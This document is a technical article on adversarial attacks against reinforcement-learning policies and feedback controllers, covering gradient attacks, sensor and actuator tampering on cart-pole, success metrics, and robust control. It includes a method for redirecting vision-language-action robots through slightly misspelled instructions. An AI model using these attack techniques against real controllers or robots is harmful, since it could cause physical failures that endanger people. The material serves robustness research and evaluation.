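# Adversarial Examples in Reinforcement Learning and Feedback Control

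## What changes when an attacked model acts instead of classifying

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a trained model get it wrong. The textbook case is an image classifier that mislabels a picture after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to see. The wrong label has no effect on the next picture.

Many trained models take actions instead of classifying inputs. They play games, keep a legged robot on its feet or steer a car, and each action partly determines what they observe next. Engineers call this a closed loop. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such models by trial and error, and feedback control is the older engineering discipline of measuring a system and correcting it as it runs. Small deliberate changes can cause these models to fail too, but the definition of an adversarial example used for images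 does not fully apply to them.

### The classifier version

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack on a classifier as a maximisation under a constraint:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from $S$, the set of allowed changes. Usually $S$ lets each entry of the input change by at most $\epsilon$, which is called the perturbation budget.

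The cheapest way to look for a good $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the answer worse. Then they move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the bad direction, once:

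$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the success of this crude attack mostly to small changes adding up across many inputs. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, which is large for a photograph, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, a network trained for the paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

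Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the allowed set (the $\Pi$ below):

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

Repeated small steps find stronger attacks than FGSM's single step because the gradient changes as the input moves. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better than PGD, but concede that it could miss isolated inputs with much higher loss.

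### A cart, a pole and the vocabulary

The standard toy problem in reinforcement learning is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The version here is the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, from the documentation of a widely used collection of simulated tasks. The hinge has no motor, so the agent can keep the pole up only by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The run ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees, if the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

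A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is what the agent sees of that state, and it may be incomplete. These definitions follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course. For the cart, four numbers serve as both state and observation: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An attack on the sensors makes the observation differ from the state, because it changes the angle the agent reads without changing the pole's true angle.

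An action is one of the two pushes. The policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to an action, and below it is usually a neural network. The physics then determines the next state from only the current state and the action. A problem with this property, together with its rewards and a rule for starting states, is called a Markov decision process. A trajectory, or rollout, is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run.

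The agent receives a reward of +1 for every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The choice of $\gamma$ affects how severe an attack appears. Suppose an attacker makes the pole fall at step 250 of 500. Without discounting, the return falls from 500 to 250. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls by only about 7.5%, because most of the discounted reward comes from the first 250 steps.

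The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would not have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Comparing $Q$ for the two pushes shows how much the choice between them affects the expected return.

### What the classifier version leaves out

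The formula above needs a correct label $y$, and a policy doesn't come with one. Nobody has written down the right push for every combination of position, speed and angle. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, who made the first attacks of this kind on game-playing policies, got round the gap by treating the policy's own favourite action as the correct one. Their attack then raises the loss against that action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) applies PGD to simple control tasks in the same way, with ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. (If the gradient's signs never changed along the way, those ten steps would land exactly where FGSM does.)

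This substitute assumes that the policy is good at its task, as Huang and colleagues state. It measures how far the attack moves the policy from the actions it would otherwise choose, which is different from how much harm the attack does. The cart has only two actions, so if the policy was about to push the wrong way, a "successful" attack would make it push the right way.

Even when the policy's original action is correct, the harm from flipping it varies enormously. When the pole is nearly upright, a wrong push does almost no harm, because the next push can undo it. If the pole leans 11.5 degrees to the right and is still drifting slowly outward, a push to the right brings it back, but a push to the left carries it past 12 degrees before the next push can take effect. That mistake has a $Q$ of about 2, where the correct action might have had several hundred. Both pushes earn the same immediate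 reward of +1, so that reward does not distinguish them. Counting flipped actions, roughly as a classifier's error rate counts mistakes, would give the harmless flip and the one that ends the episode equal weight.

The altered action also changes the model's later inputs. An attack on one picture in a test set doesn't affect the next picture, but if an attack makes the policy push the cart the wrong way, every later reading comes from a different position and speed. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish false observations from changes to the physics. A false observation does not itself change the true state, so it matters only if it changes the action the policy takes at that step. A change to the physics alters the rest of the run even if it lasts for a single step.

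Feedback also helps the defender. Unlike a classifier, which processes each image only once, a policy that has just pushed the wrong way receives the pole's new angle a moment later and can push back. Whether a small error dies out or grows depends on the system and the policy together.

The attacker can also spread its attack over many time steps. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an adversary that learned to apply forces to a cart and pole. When the pole was already tilted, it pushed to worsen the tilt. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further, possibly off the end of the track. Pushing against the motion would have done less, since the controller could then slow the cart and steady the pole. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous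 Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018) describes a similar adversary that attacks the sensors. It corrupts a single reading, the sine of the pole's angle, and tries to tip the pole past 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) within 200 steps.

In control problems like cart-pole, the number of time steps may matter more than the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that a cart-pole controller should be a poor target, because small changes to only four inputs add up to very little. But an attacker who can bias a reading at each of several hundred steps can also build up an effect over time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) tests something close to this on a trained cart-pole network, with a persistent error in the pole-angle reading only. An attack that used a model of the whole closed loop exposed a weakness that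 exhaustive random trials missed. This result covers one network on one toy task, but it is a reason not to treat survival under random noise as evidence of safety.

### Where an attacker can get in

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. For a policy that has finished training, that list needs some editing. Rewards drop out, because the agent uses them only while it learns. Poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns from, and backdoors, which plant a hidden trigger in it, act during training and are a different problem. The environment is worth splitting up, since a slippery floor and a hostile opponent call for very different kinds of access. With instructions added, that makes six ways in:

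- Observations. The attacker needs to write to the data somewhere between the sensor and the policy. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest malicious software in the program that processes camera images, or interference with a wireless link between a robot and its computer.
- Actions. Here the attacker needs the other end of the pipe, between the policy and the motors. Xiao and colleagues mention tampered actuator hardware and weaknesses in a Bluetooth connection that carries control signals.
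- Physical dynamics, meaning the way the world responds to an action. An attacker could change the surface of a road or shift the distribution of a robot's mass. This takes physical access to the machine or the ground under it, and none to the software.
- Other agents. The attacker only needs a place in the same world, as an opponent or another road user. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacking player trains against a fixed victim without seeing inside it, and wins by moving in ways that produce confusing but perfectly genuine observations. What it does need is plenty of practice against that victim.
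- Surroundings, such as objects, markings and targets. Huang and colleagues raise the possibility of paint on a road that confuses a lane-following car, which would require only access to the road. *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) combines this route with the physical one: its attacker moves a target on the cart's track and also controls the friction.
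- Instructions. Some robots take a written command along with their camera images. Anyone who can give the robot text, or alter the text on its way, can try to attack through the wording.

These categories overlap. Schott and colleagues class tampering with actions as a change to the dynamics, because the two look alike to the policy. In both cases, it orders a push to the left and the cart does something else. They also distinguish changes to the world by when they happen. Suppose a car decides to change lanes. If the surrounding traffic shifts after the decision but before the manoeuvre, the car acts on outdated information. If the traffic shifts just after the manoeuvre, the car can see the new arrangement before it decides again.

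Besides access, an attacker needs some knowledge of the policy. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to query the policy by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by nudging each input up and then down and noting the difference in output, which takes two queries per input. The cart has four inputs, so the estimate takes eight queries. The game-playing policies of Huang and colleagues take four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so a single gradient takes 56,448 queries, and the game keeps running in the meantime. An attacker who cannot query the policy at all can train a substitute on the same task, attack that, and hope the perturbation also works on the real one.

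Xiao and colleagues sort twelve attacks by these requirements. They rate three as too slow to run in real time. They judge that an attacker could physically carry out only one, a search over the environment's dynamics. The other eleven are attacks on observations and actions.

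## What counts as an adversarial trajectory

Suppose someone tampers with the cart's sensors and the pole falls. That alone doesn't make the run an adversarial trajectory, the whole-run counterpart of an adversarial example. If the attacker blanked out all four readings, anyone could have predicted the fall. If the pole was already past saving, the tampering did nothing. A usable definition has to settle four things:

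- what the attacker may change
- how much, at each step and over the whole run
- what must still look normal
- which result counts as success

Change only the last of these, and the same run can go from a successful attack to a failed one.

### What may change, and by how much

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal setting for observation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The policy picks its action from $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on $s$ and that action. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of allowed readings, because the problem can become trivial without such a limit. Other kinds of attack need their own version of $B(s)$, such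 as a range of friction values or a list of permitted edits to an instruction.

Usually $B(s)$ contains every reading within $\epsilon$ of the true one. On the cart-pole task, the same $\epsilon$ allows a much larger relative change in some readings than in others. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can shift the cart's position by 0.05 units on a track that allows 2.4 either way, or about 2%. The simulator measures the pole's angle in radians, so the attacker can shift it by almost 3 degrees, about 24% of the 12 degrees allowed.

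A per-step budget renews at every step. A budget for the whole run could instead limit how many steps the attacker may attack. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports that well-timed attacks on 25% of the steps significantly cut the rewards of agents playing five Atari games. An attacker limited to 125 of 500 steps has to choose them well and keep count of how many it has used. Such an attacker falls outside Zhang and colleagues' analysis, which covers only adversaries that react to the current state and always in the same way.

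### What has to look normal

For images, the usual requirement is that a person shouldn't notice the change. That requirement has no obvious meaning for a joint angle or a velocity. If an attack changes a reading from 1.0 to 1.5 degrees, nobody can tell by looking at the new value, because 1.5 degrees is also a plausible angle.

A small perturbation budget is a poor measure of whether an observation is normal, even for camera images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a frame from a simulated car that PGD has altered by up to 15/255 per pixel value. The noise is easy to see, but the frame still shows the same scene, with the pedestrians standing where they were.

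For numerical sensors, one replacement is a bound on the sensor's own measurement error. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a natural choice for $B(s)$, since the reading stays meaningful even though it is inaccurate. This also fixes the problem with units, because each sensor gets its own limit. If the angle sensor is accurate to within half a degree, a controller that fails under a perturbation within that range could also fail from ordinary measurement error.

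Another criterion is physical feasibility. Sun and colleagues call a state valid if some policy could reach it from the start. A cart 3 units from the centre isn't valid, because the run ends when the cart reaches 2.4. Listing every valid state is impractical for images, so they accept any image close enough to a valid one and estimate the distance with a network trained to reconstruct normal frames. A frame the network reconstructs badly is probably unrealistic.

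A sequence of readings can be impossible even if each reading is feasible on its own. Each step of the cart-pole simulator lasts a fiftieth of a second, so a pole turning at 5 degrees per second moves only a tenth of a degree per step. If the velocity reading shows that speed while the angle reading jumps from 1 to 2 degrees in one step, the readings are inconsistent. Sun and colleagues therefore define a history-aligned observation as one that could have followed what the agent saw before. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) limits how far the statistics of the whole observed sequence may depart from those of unattacked runs.

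An attacker could still feed the controller a flawless recording of a balanced pole while the real one falls over. Software that monitors only the readings couldn't detect the attack, but a technician standing next to the cart could. Sun and colleagues cover this case with a separate condition, trajectory faithfulness, which caps the total distance between observed and true states over the last few steps. An attack needs to meet this condition only if whoever is checking can see the real system.

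When an attacker alters a written instruction, how a human would read it matters again. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) requires that the altered text differ only slightly from the original, be readable, contain no words for the attacker's goal and still read as the same command. For example, "Put the bowl on the staove" meets these requirements.

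### Five tests of success

The simplest test is whether the attack changed an action. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for attacks on agents that use a learned model of the world, and it measures the share of decisions that the false observation changes. For continuous actions such as motor torques, it counts only changes above a small threshold, because almost any false observation shifts the output slightly.

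A simple example shows how this test can go wrong. Suppose a controller keeps an almost upright pole rocking by a fraction of a degree by repeating the pushes left, right, right, left. At the start of each round the pole is upright and still, and the controller only slightly favors left, so a tiny error in the reading can make it push right. The pole then tips slightly the other way, and the controller, now reading correctly, pushes left, left, right. (This ignores gravity, which at such angles only requires an occasional extra correction.) Over 500 steps the attacker changes 125 decisions, but a step-by-step comparison of the two runs shows that all 500 pushes differ, because the attacked run is the mirror image of the other. Both runs have a return of 500.

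Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, accept that switching to an equally good action is not a problem. When they train a policy to resist attack, they penalise possible switches between actions in proportion to how much worse the new action is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, build the same idea into a definition. If $a_\nu$ is the action that the policy chooses from the false reading, the reading is adversarial only when

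$$Q^*(s, a_\nu) < \max_a Q^*(s, a)$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected return under the best possible play afterwards. Because $Q^*$ uses the true state $s$, none of the 125 changed pushes qualifies. After either push, a good controller can keep the pole up to the end.

Counting changed actions isn't useless, though. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no allowed reading shifts the policy's action probabilities much, the return can't fall much either. The worst loss is at most $\alpha$ times the largest shift, measured from 0 to 1, with

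$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. For the cart with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the discounted return can never exceed 100. So the bound carries information only when the shift stays below about half a percentage point.

The second test measures the return directly. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) counts any false observation that leaves the return below what the trained policy would otherwise have earned. That is very broad, and since the pole starts from a slightly different position each time, some runs come out worse by luck. Hence the need for averages and a set amount. *WMAttack* scores the drop in expected return as

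$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the expected returns without and with the attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) starts from the other end. It fixes a target for the expected return and defines the certified radius, the size of perturbation that a guarantee covers, as a function of that target.

In the earlier case of the pole leaning 11.5 degrees, one wrong push ends the run. If the attacker forces that push after 100 steps, the return is about 102. If we treat these single runs as averages, $D$ is about 0.79, and the attack changed roughly 1% of the actions. The mirror-image attack changed 25% of the actions but has a $D$ of zero, so ranking the attacks by the share of actions changed makes the harmless one look about 25 times stronger.

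A threshold on the return, such as a loss of at least 90%, can still group very different failures together. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes earlier attacks that made a simulated agent stop moving, which left it with less than a tenth of its normal reward. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning instead made the agent move away from its goal and collect a large negative return.

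The return also measures only what the designer chose to reward. If an attacker lures the cart 2 units to the right while the pole stays up, the return is still 500, because the cart earns its +1 anywhere on the track. But the attack may have succeeded, for example if the attacker wanted the cart to hit something next to the track. The third test detects such attacks by checking whether the system reaches a state that the attacker chose. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, one method steered agents to a chosen state within 40 steps, with a success rate above 70% in three of the five games. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker its own reward to maximise. They note that this often amounts to minimising the victim's value, but the reward can also represent other goals.

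For a robot with a task, briefly reaching the attacker's target state may not be enough. Puthumanaillam and colleagues apply a stricter rule, which requires the attacker's arrangement to hold at the end of the run and the user's task to fail. If the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate, a bowl that only passes over the plate doesn't count, and neither does one that lands on the floor. In their experiments, the two conditions mostly held together. With OpenVLA, one of the nine robot policies they tested, the user's task failed in 94.6% of the eligible runs and the attacker's arrangement held at the end in 93.2%. The lured cart would not count under this rule if the user had asked only for an upright pole, because the pole stayed upright.

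The last test is whether the system broke a safety rule under disturbances likely enough to occur. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) treats safety violations separately from the worst-case return. It notes that conventional training with safety constraints avoids violations only on the unperturbed sequence of states. The lured cart, despite its perfect return, would violate a rule that it must stay within 1.5 units of the centre. Adaptive stress testing, a family of methods, addresses likelihood by searching for the most probable disturbances that lead to a failure.

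Likelihood is a sensible criterion for disturbances such as gusts of wind and worn sensors. It is much less useful for a deliberate attacker, who can choose a sequence of sensor errors that would arise by chance only once in a billion runs.

### When no policy could have kept the pole up

Suppose the attacker freezes all four readings at zero. The pole starts with a small random tilt, and the controller cannot tell which way it leans. With any controller, the pole will fall long before step 500 in almost every run. This is an excellent attack when measured by the return, but that leaves open whether the policy is at fault.

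On one view, any loss the attacker can cause within the budget counts, whether or not another policy would have done better. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses the strongest attacker against a fixed policy in this way, to give a lower bound on the return that the agent can receive. This bound is the right number for deciding whether to run a machine near people, because a robot that falls on someone does the same damage whether or not a better policy could have kept it upright.

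The opposing view is that a trajectory should count as adversarial only if a competent policy could have survived it. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for an optimal policy adapted to the attack. They give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can wipe out nearly everything the agent observes and the agent can still recover, because neighbouring positions lead to much the same future. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. A robust policy should take a slightly longer way round if there is one, so a policy that walks onto the bridge is at fault only if it had another route.

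There are also practical reasons for this view. A test that every policy fails can't separate good policies from bad ones, and an agent that trains against an impossible attack gets no useful feedback. The reward-preserving attacks in the paper's title are limited so that the agent can still achieve a set share of the return.

It is hard to say what a competent policy could have done, because the answer depends on what information the policy is allowed to use. Suppose the attacker reverses the sign of every reading, so that a lean to the right appears as a lean to the left. A controller built for this attack pushes the opposite way and loses nothing. Schott and colleagues compare against a policy adapted to the attack, so by their standard an ordinary controller's loss was avoidable. But the attacker may choose whether to reverse the signs after the controller is finished, and a controller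 that reacts only to the current reading can't handle both cases.

Zhang and colleagues use this harder standard, in which each policy faces the adversary that is worst for it. In their three-state example, the adversary swaps readings so that the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward. A policy that acts at random does better because its actions don't depend on the readings. They also prove that in some problems no policy is best from every state under attack, so there may be no single competent policy to compare with.

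Their proof concerns policies without memory, and this matters a lot for the reversed sensors. A controller that remembers its last action can push right, see the cart apparently moving left, and work out after a single step that the sensors are reversed. It can then avoid almost all of the loss that is unavoidable for a controller without memory.

Li and colleagues argue that the problem rarely comes up for small perturbations. They assume that the optimal action is the same at the true state and at every reading within $\epsilon$ of it. Under that assumption, the policy that is best without an attack is also best against the strongest attacker and loses nothing to it, so any loss comes from flaws in the trained policy. They show that exceptions can occur only near states where two actions tie or where $Q^*$ jumps, and they expect such states to be rare in complicated tasks. To explain why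 trained policies still fail, they construct an example in which a value estimate is almost exactly right on average, yet every state has a harmful reading close to it.

Cart-pole does violate the assumption. In some states only a push to the right will save the pole, and in neighboring states either push will, so a small error can make one kind of state look like the other. A controller can handle this error by pushing right in both. For each reading, it only needs one push that is safe in every state the reading could have come from. If the angle error is at most 1 degree, such a push exists except in the most precarious positions. If the error can reach 12 degrees, a reading of zero could come from a pole about to fall to the left or one about to fall to the right, so the attacker can make either push wrong.

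The two views are less opposed than they look, because the total loss splits into a part for each. Write $J^*$ for the best return possible without an attack, $J^*_\nu$ for the best return that any policy could get under attack $\nu$, and $J_\nu$ for what the policy under test actually gets:

$$J^* - J_\nu = (J^* - J^*_\nu) + (J^*_\nu - J_\nu)$$

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, and the second is the loss due to the policy. If the best controller with frozen readings averaged 40 steps and the one under test averaged 35, then 460 of the 465 lost steps would be a reason to improve the sensor, and only 5 a reason to retrain the policy. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also moves away from the raw worst-case return, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a measure of shortfall, over all adversaries. In practice, such a policy avoids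 actions whose outcomes differ greatly between neighbouring states.

Computing $J^*_\nu$ requires training a new policy for every attack, which takes little compute for a cart but a lot for a robot arm. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use less compute by keeping only the scenes in which the robot carries out the original instruction correctly and can also do the attacker's task when asked directly. This doesn't strictly prove that the robot could have followed the altered instruction, but an alteration as small as one extra letter in "stove" is unlikely to have made the task impossible.

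## How a feedback loop amplifies or absorbs small errors

However an evaluator measures success, the harm from an attack depends on whether the feedback loop amplifies or absorbs each error. For a system with one state and a linear controller, simple arithmetic is enough to work this out.

### One number to control

Let $x$ be the distance of some machine from where it should be. Without control, the distance grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes back in proportion to a sensor reading, and an attacker can shift that reading by up to 0.1:

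$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,(x_t + d_t), \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1$$

The number $k$ is the controller's gain, meaning how hard it reacts to a given reading. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)\,x_t - k\,d_t$$

So each step multiplies the old deviation by $1.2 - k$ and adds a new error of size $k|d_t|$. Without new errors, the deviation shrinks toward zero for any $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2.

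With $k = 0.4$, the loop keeps 80% of the state's deviation from its target at each step. A constant sensor error of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the deviation per step, so the state settles 0.2 from its target, where the loop removes 20% of 0.2, or 0.04, per step. If the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, successive contributions mostly cancel, and the state swings about 0.02 to either side of its target.

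With $k = 2.1$, the controller overcorrects. Each step sends the state to the other side of the target, at 90% of its previous distance. A constant error now mostly cancels itself and leaves the state only 0.11 from the target. An alternating error pushes the state in the direction of each swing, and the state ends up swinging 2.1 to either side of the target, or 21 times the sensor error. The swings build up gradually from zero, reaching 1.4 after ten steps and 1.9 after 22.

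| Gain $k$ | Constant error | Alternating error | Random error (typical size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2.1 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 0.48 |

The attacker has the same budget in every cell. If someone found that a constant bias works best against the first controller and then tried only that attack on the third, they would conclude that the third controller is the most robust.

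The last column is the root-mean-square deviation when a coin flip decides the sign of each error. For $k = 2.1$, the worst attack causes a deviation more than four times as large, because random signs almost never alternate for long enough. Random trials can therefore miss a weakness, as they did for the cart-pole network with the persistent angle error.

At $k = 1.2$, nothing carries over from one step to the next, so the attacker's timing makes no difference. No controller that reacts only to the current reading can guarantee that the state stays closer to zero than 0.12. A reading of zero could come from a true state of 0.1 or −0.1, and any command sends those two to next states 0.24 apart, so at least one ends up 0.12 or more from zero. The sensor error therefore makes a worst-case loss of 0.12 unavoidable, and any loss beyond that is due to the policy. In the worst case, the controller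 with $k = 0.4$ adds 0.08 and the one with $k = 2.1$ adds 1.98.

### When the motor has a limit

The calculation so far lets the controller give commands of any size. Suppose the motor can't do more than $|u| \le 1$. If $x$ is above 5, growth adds more than 1 per step, and even full power in the right direction can't keep up:

$$x_{t+1} - 5 \;\ge\; 1.2\,(x_t - 5)$$

Once the state exceeds 5, the excess at least doubles every four steps, and no controller can bring the state back, however accurate its readings are. At exactly 5, a controller can at best hold the state there. The same is true in the negative direction, with −5 as the limit.

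When the state is below 5, the limit on the control input can help. With $k = 2.1$, it cuts off the overcorrections, so sensor errors within the budget of 0.1 can push a state that starts near zero no further than about 0.55, compared with 2.1 without the limit.

Suppose the attacker has a much bigger budget against the controller with $k = 0.4$. A constant bias of 2.4 pushes the state towards 4.8, and the state returns to zero when the attack stops. A constant bias of 2.6 pushes the state past 5 after 15 steps, and the state then keeps growing even if the attack stops and the sensor is perfectly accurate. The 8% larger attack causes a permanent failure, whereas in a purely linear loop it would only make the deviation 8% larger.

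### Worst-case gain

For loops with many states, engineers summarise the table above in a single number, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) writes it as

$$\|T_{zw}\|_\infty = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\|z\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

where $w$ is the disturbance over the whole run, $z$ is the output that should stay small, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. This is the H-infinity norm. If $w$ is the sensor error and $z$ the state, it comes to 2, 1.2 and 21 for the three controllers. The H2 norm describes the response to white noise instead, and for the same controllers it is about 0.67, 1.2 and 4.8.

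In this one-state loop, the H-infinity norm equals the largest ratio of peak deviation to peak error. In general the two differ, because the norm limits the disturbance's total energy (its sum of squares) without separately limiting the size of each error. An attacker who can change each of 100 readings by up to 0.1 has a total energy of at most 1. But an energy limit of 1 would also allow a single error of 1 at the worst possible moment.

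H-infinity control means choosing the controller that makes this worst-case gain as small as possible. *Competitive Control* (2021) notes that nobody knows a general closed form for that controller. Engineers therefore usually fix a level $g$, look for any controller whose gain stays below it, and lower $g$ until they find none. (Control papers call this level $\gamma$, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

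The search for such a controller is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The controller tries to make the following sum small, and an opponent who picks the disturbance tries to make it large:

$$J = \sum_t \left( \|z_t\|^2 - g^2 \|w_t\|^2 \right)$$

The second term penalizes the opponent for the energy it uses. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) gives the standard solution for a known linear system, which is a unique saddle point: a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Both strategies are linear functions of the state, so the strongest opponent in this setting only has to multiply the current state by a fixed matrix and apply the result.

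*A Riccati Approach to Mixed H_2/H_∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2026) warns that "worst-case disturbance" refers to the opponent's best reply in the game, which is different from an input that reaches the maximum gain. If the system starts at rest and the controller holds the gain below $g$, the opponent's penalty for any nonzero disturbance exceeds its reward, so its best reply is to do nothing. The disturbance that comes closest to the maximum gain is a long, steady oscillation, like the alternating error above. An attacker with a fixed budget and no penalty for using it would choose something much more like the oscillation.

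### Optimal on average, with no safety margin

Before H-infinity methods, the standard optimal design was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It minimises the average cost, assuming a linear system, Gaussian noise, and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the command. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy readings, and its regulator turns the estimate into a command.

In continuous time, a regulator that uses the exact state is guaranteed to keep the loop stable if the motor delivers anything more than half the commanded force, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such tolerance, however small, is guaranteed when the regulator has to use the filter's estimate instead.

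His proof is a counterexample with two states. Suppose the motor multiplies every command by $m$, while the filter assumes $m = 1$. For stability it is necessary that

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

where $q$ is the weight that the designer puts on keeping the state small and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the noise driving the system. With $q = \sigma = 1$, a motor 6% stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. With both at 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough. Larger values shrink the margin further, with no lower limit, and the controller is optimal for its stated problem every time.

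The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the next state partly from the command just given. If the command has a slightly different effect than predicted, the estimate is wrong, and the next command is based on that wrong estimate. Doyle also pointed out that engineers had been turning up these same two settings as a rule of thumb for making a design less sensitive. He advised testing the margin of each design separately.

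Reinforcement learning also usually maximises an average, the expected return, so a high score under the training simulator's noise is no evidence that the policy would still work if someone made a motor 1% stronger.

### What robustness costs

A designer can regain some margin by accepting worse average performance, as the scalar loop shows. With $k = 0.4$, which is almost the best choice against random sensor errors, those errors cause a typical deviation of 0.07, but an attacker can raise the deviation to 0.2. With $k = 1.2$, an attacker can cause a deviation of only 0.12, but the typical deviation from random errors also rises to 0.12.

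Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, work out how the tradeoff between performance and robustness depends on the system. They assume that the controller sees the true state and that disturbances push the state directly. Part of the disturbance is random noise, and the rest comes from an attacker who knows everything up to the present, including the current noise, but not the future. The attacker's budget limits the average squared push, so the attacker can push less at some times and harder when it would do more damage. The controller's goal is to minimise the expected cost under both parts of the disturbance together.

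They first solve the version in which the attacker pays $g^2$ per unit of energy, as in the game above. The best push turns out to be a fixed multiple of the state that the system would otherwise have reached next. For a single state with a push in the same units, the multiple is

$$\frac{P}{g^2 - P}$$

where $P$ measures how expensive the future is from a given state and comes from a matrix equation (a Riccati equation) that standard software solves. The attacker therefore pushes the system further the way it was already going, which is also what the learned adversary did to the tilted pole. For a fixed budget, they search over $g$ by repeated halving until the attacker's average energy use matches the budget. Once $g$ is known, a formula gives the worst push, with no need for a search like PGD's.

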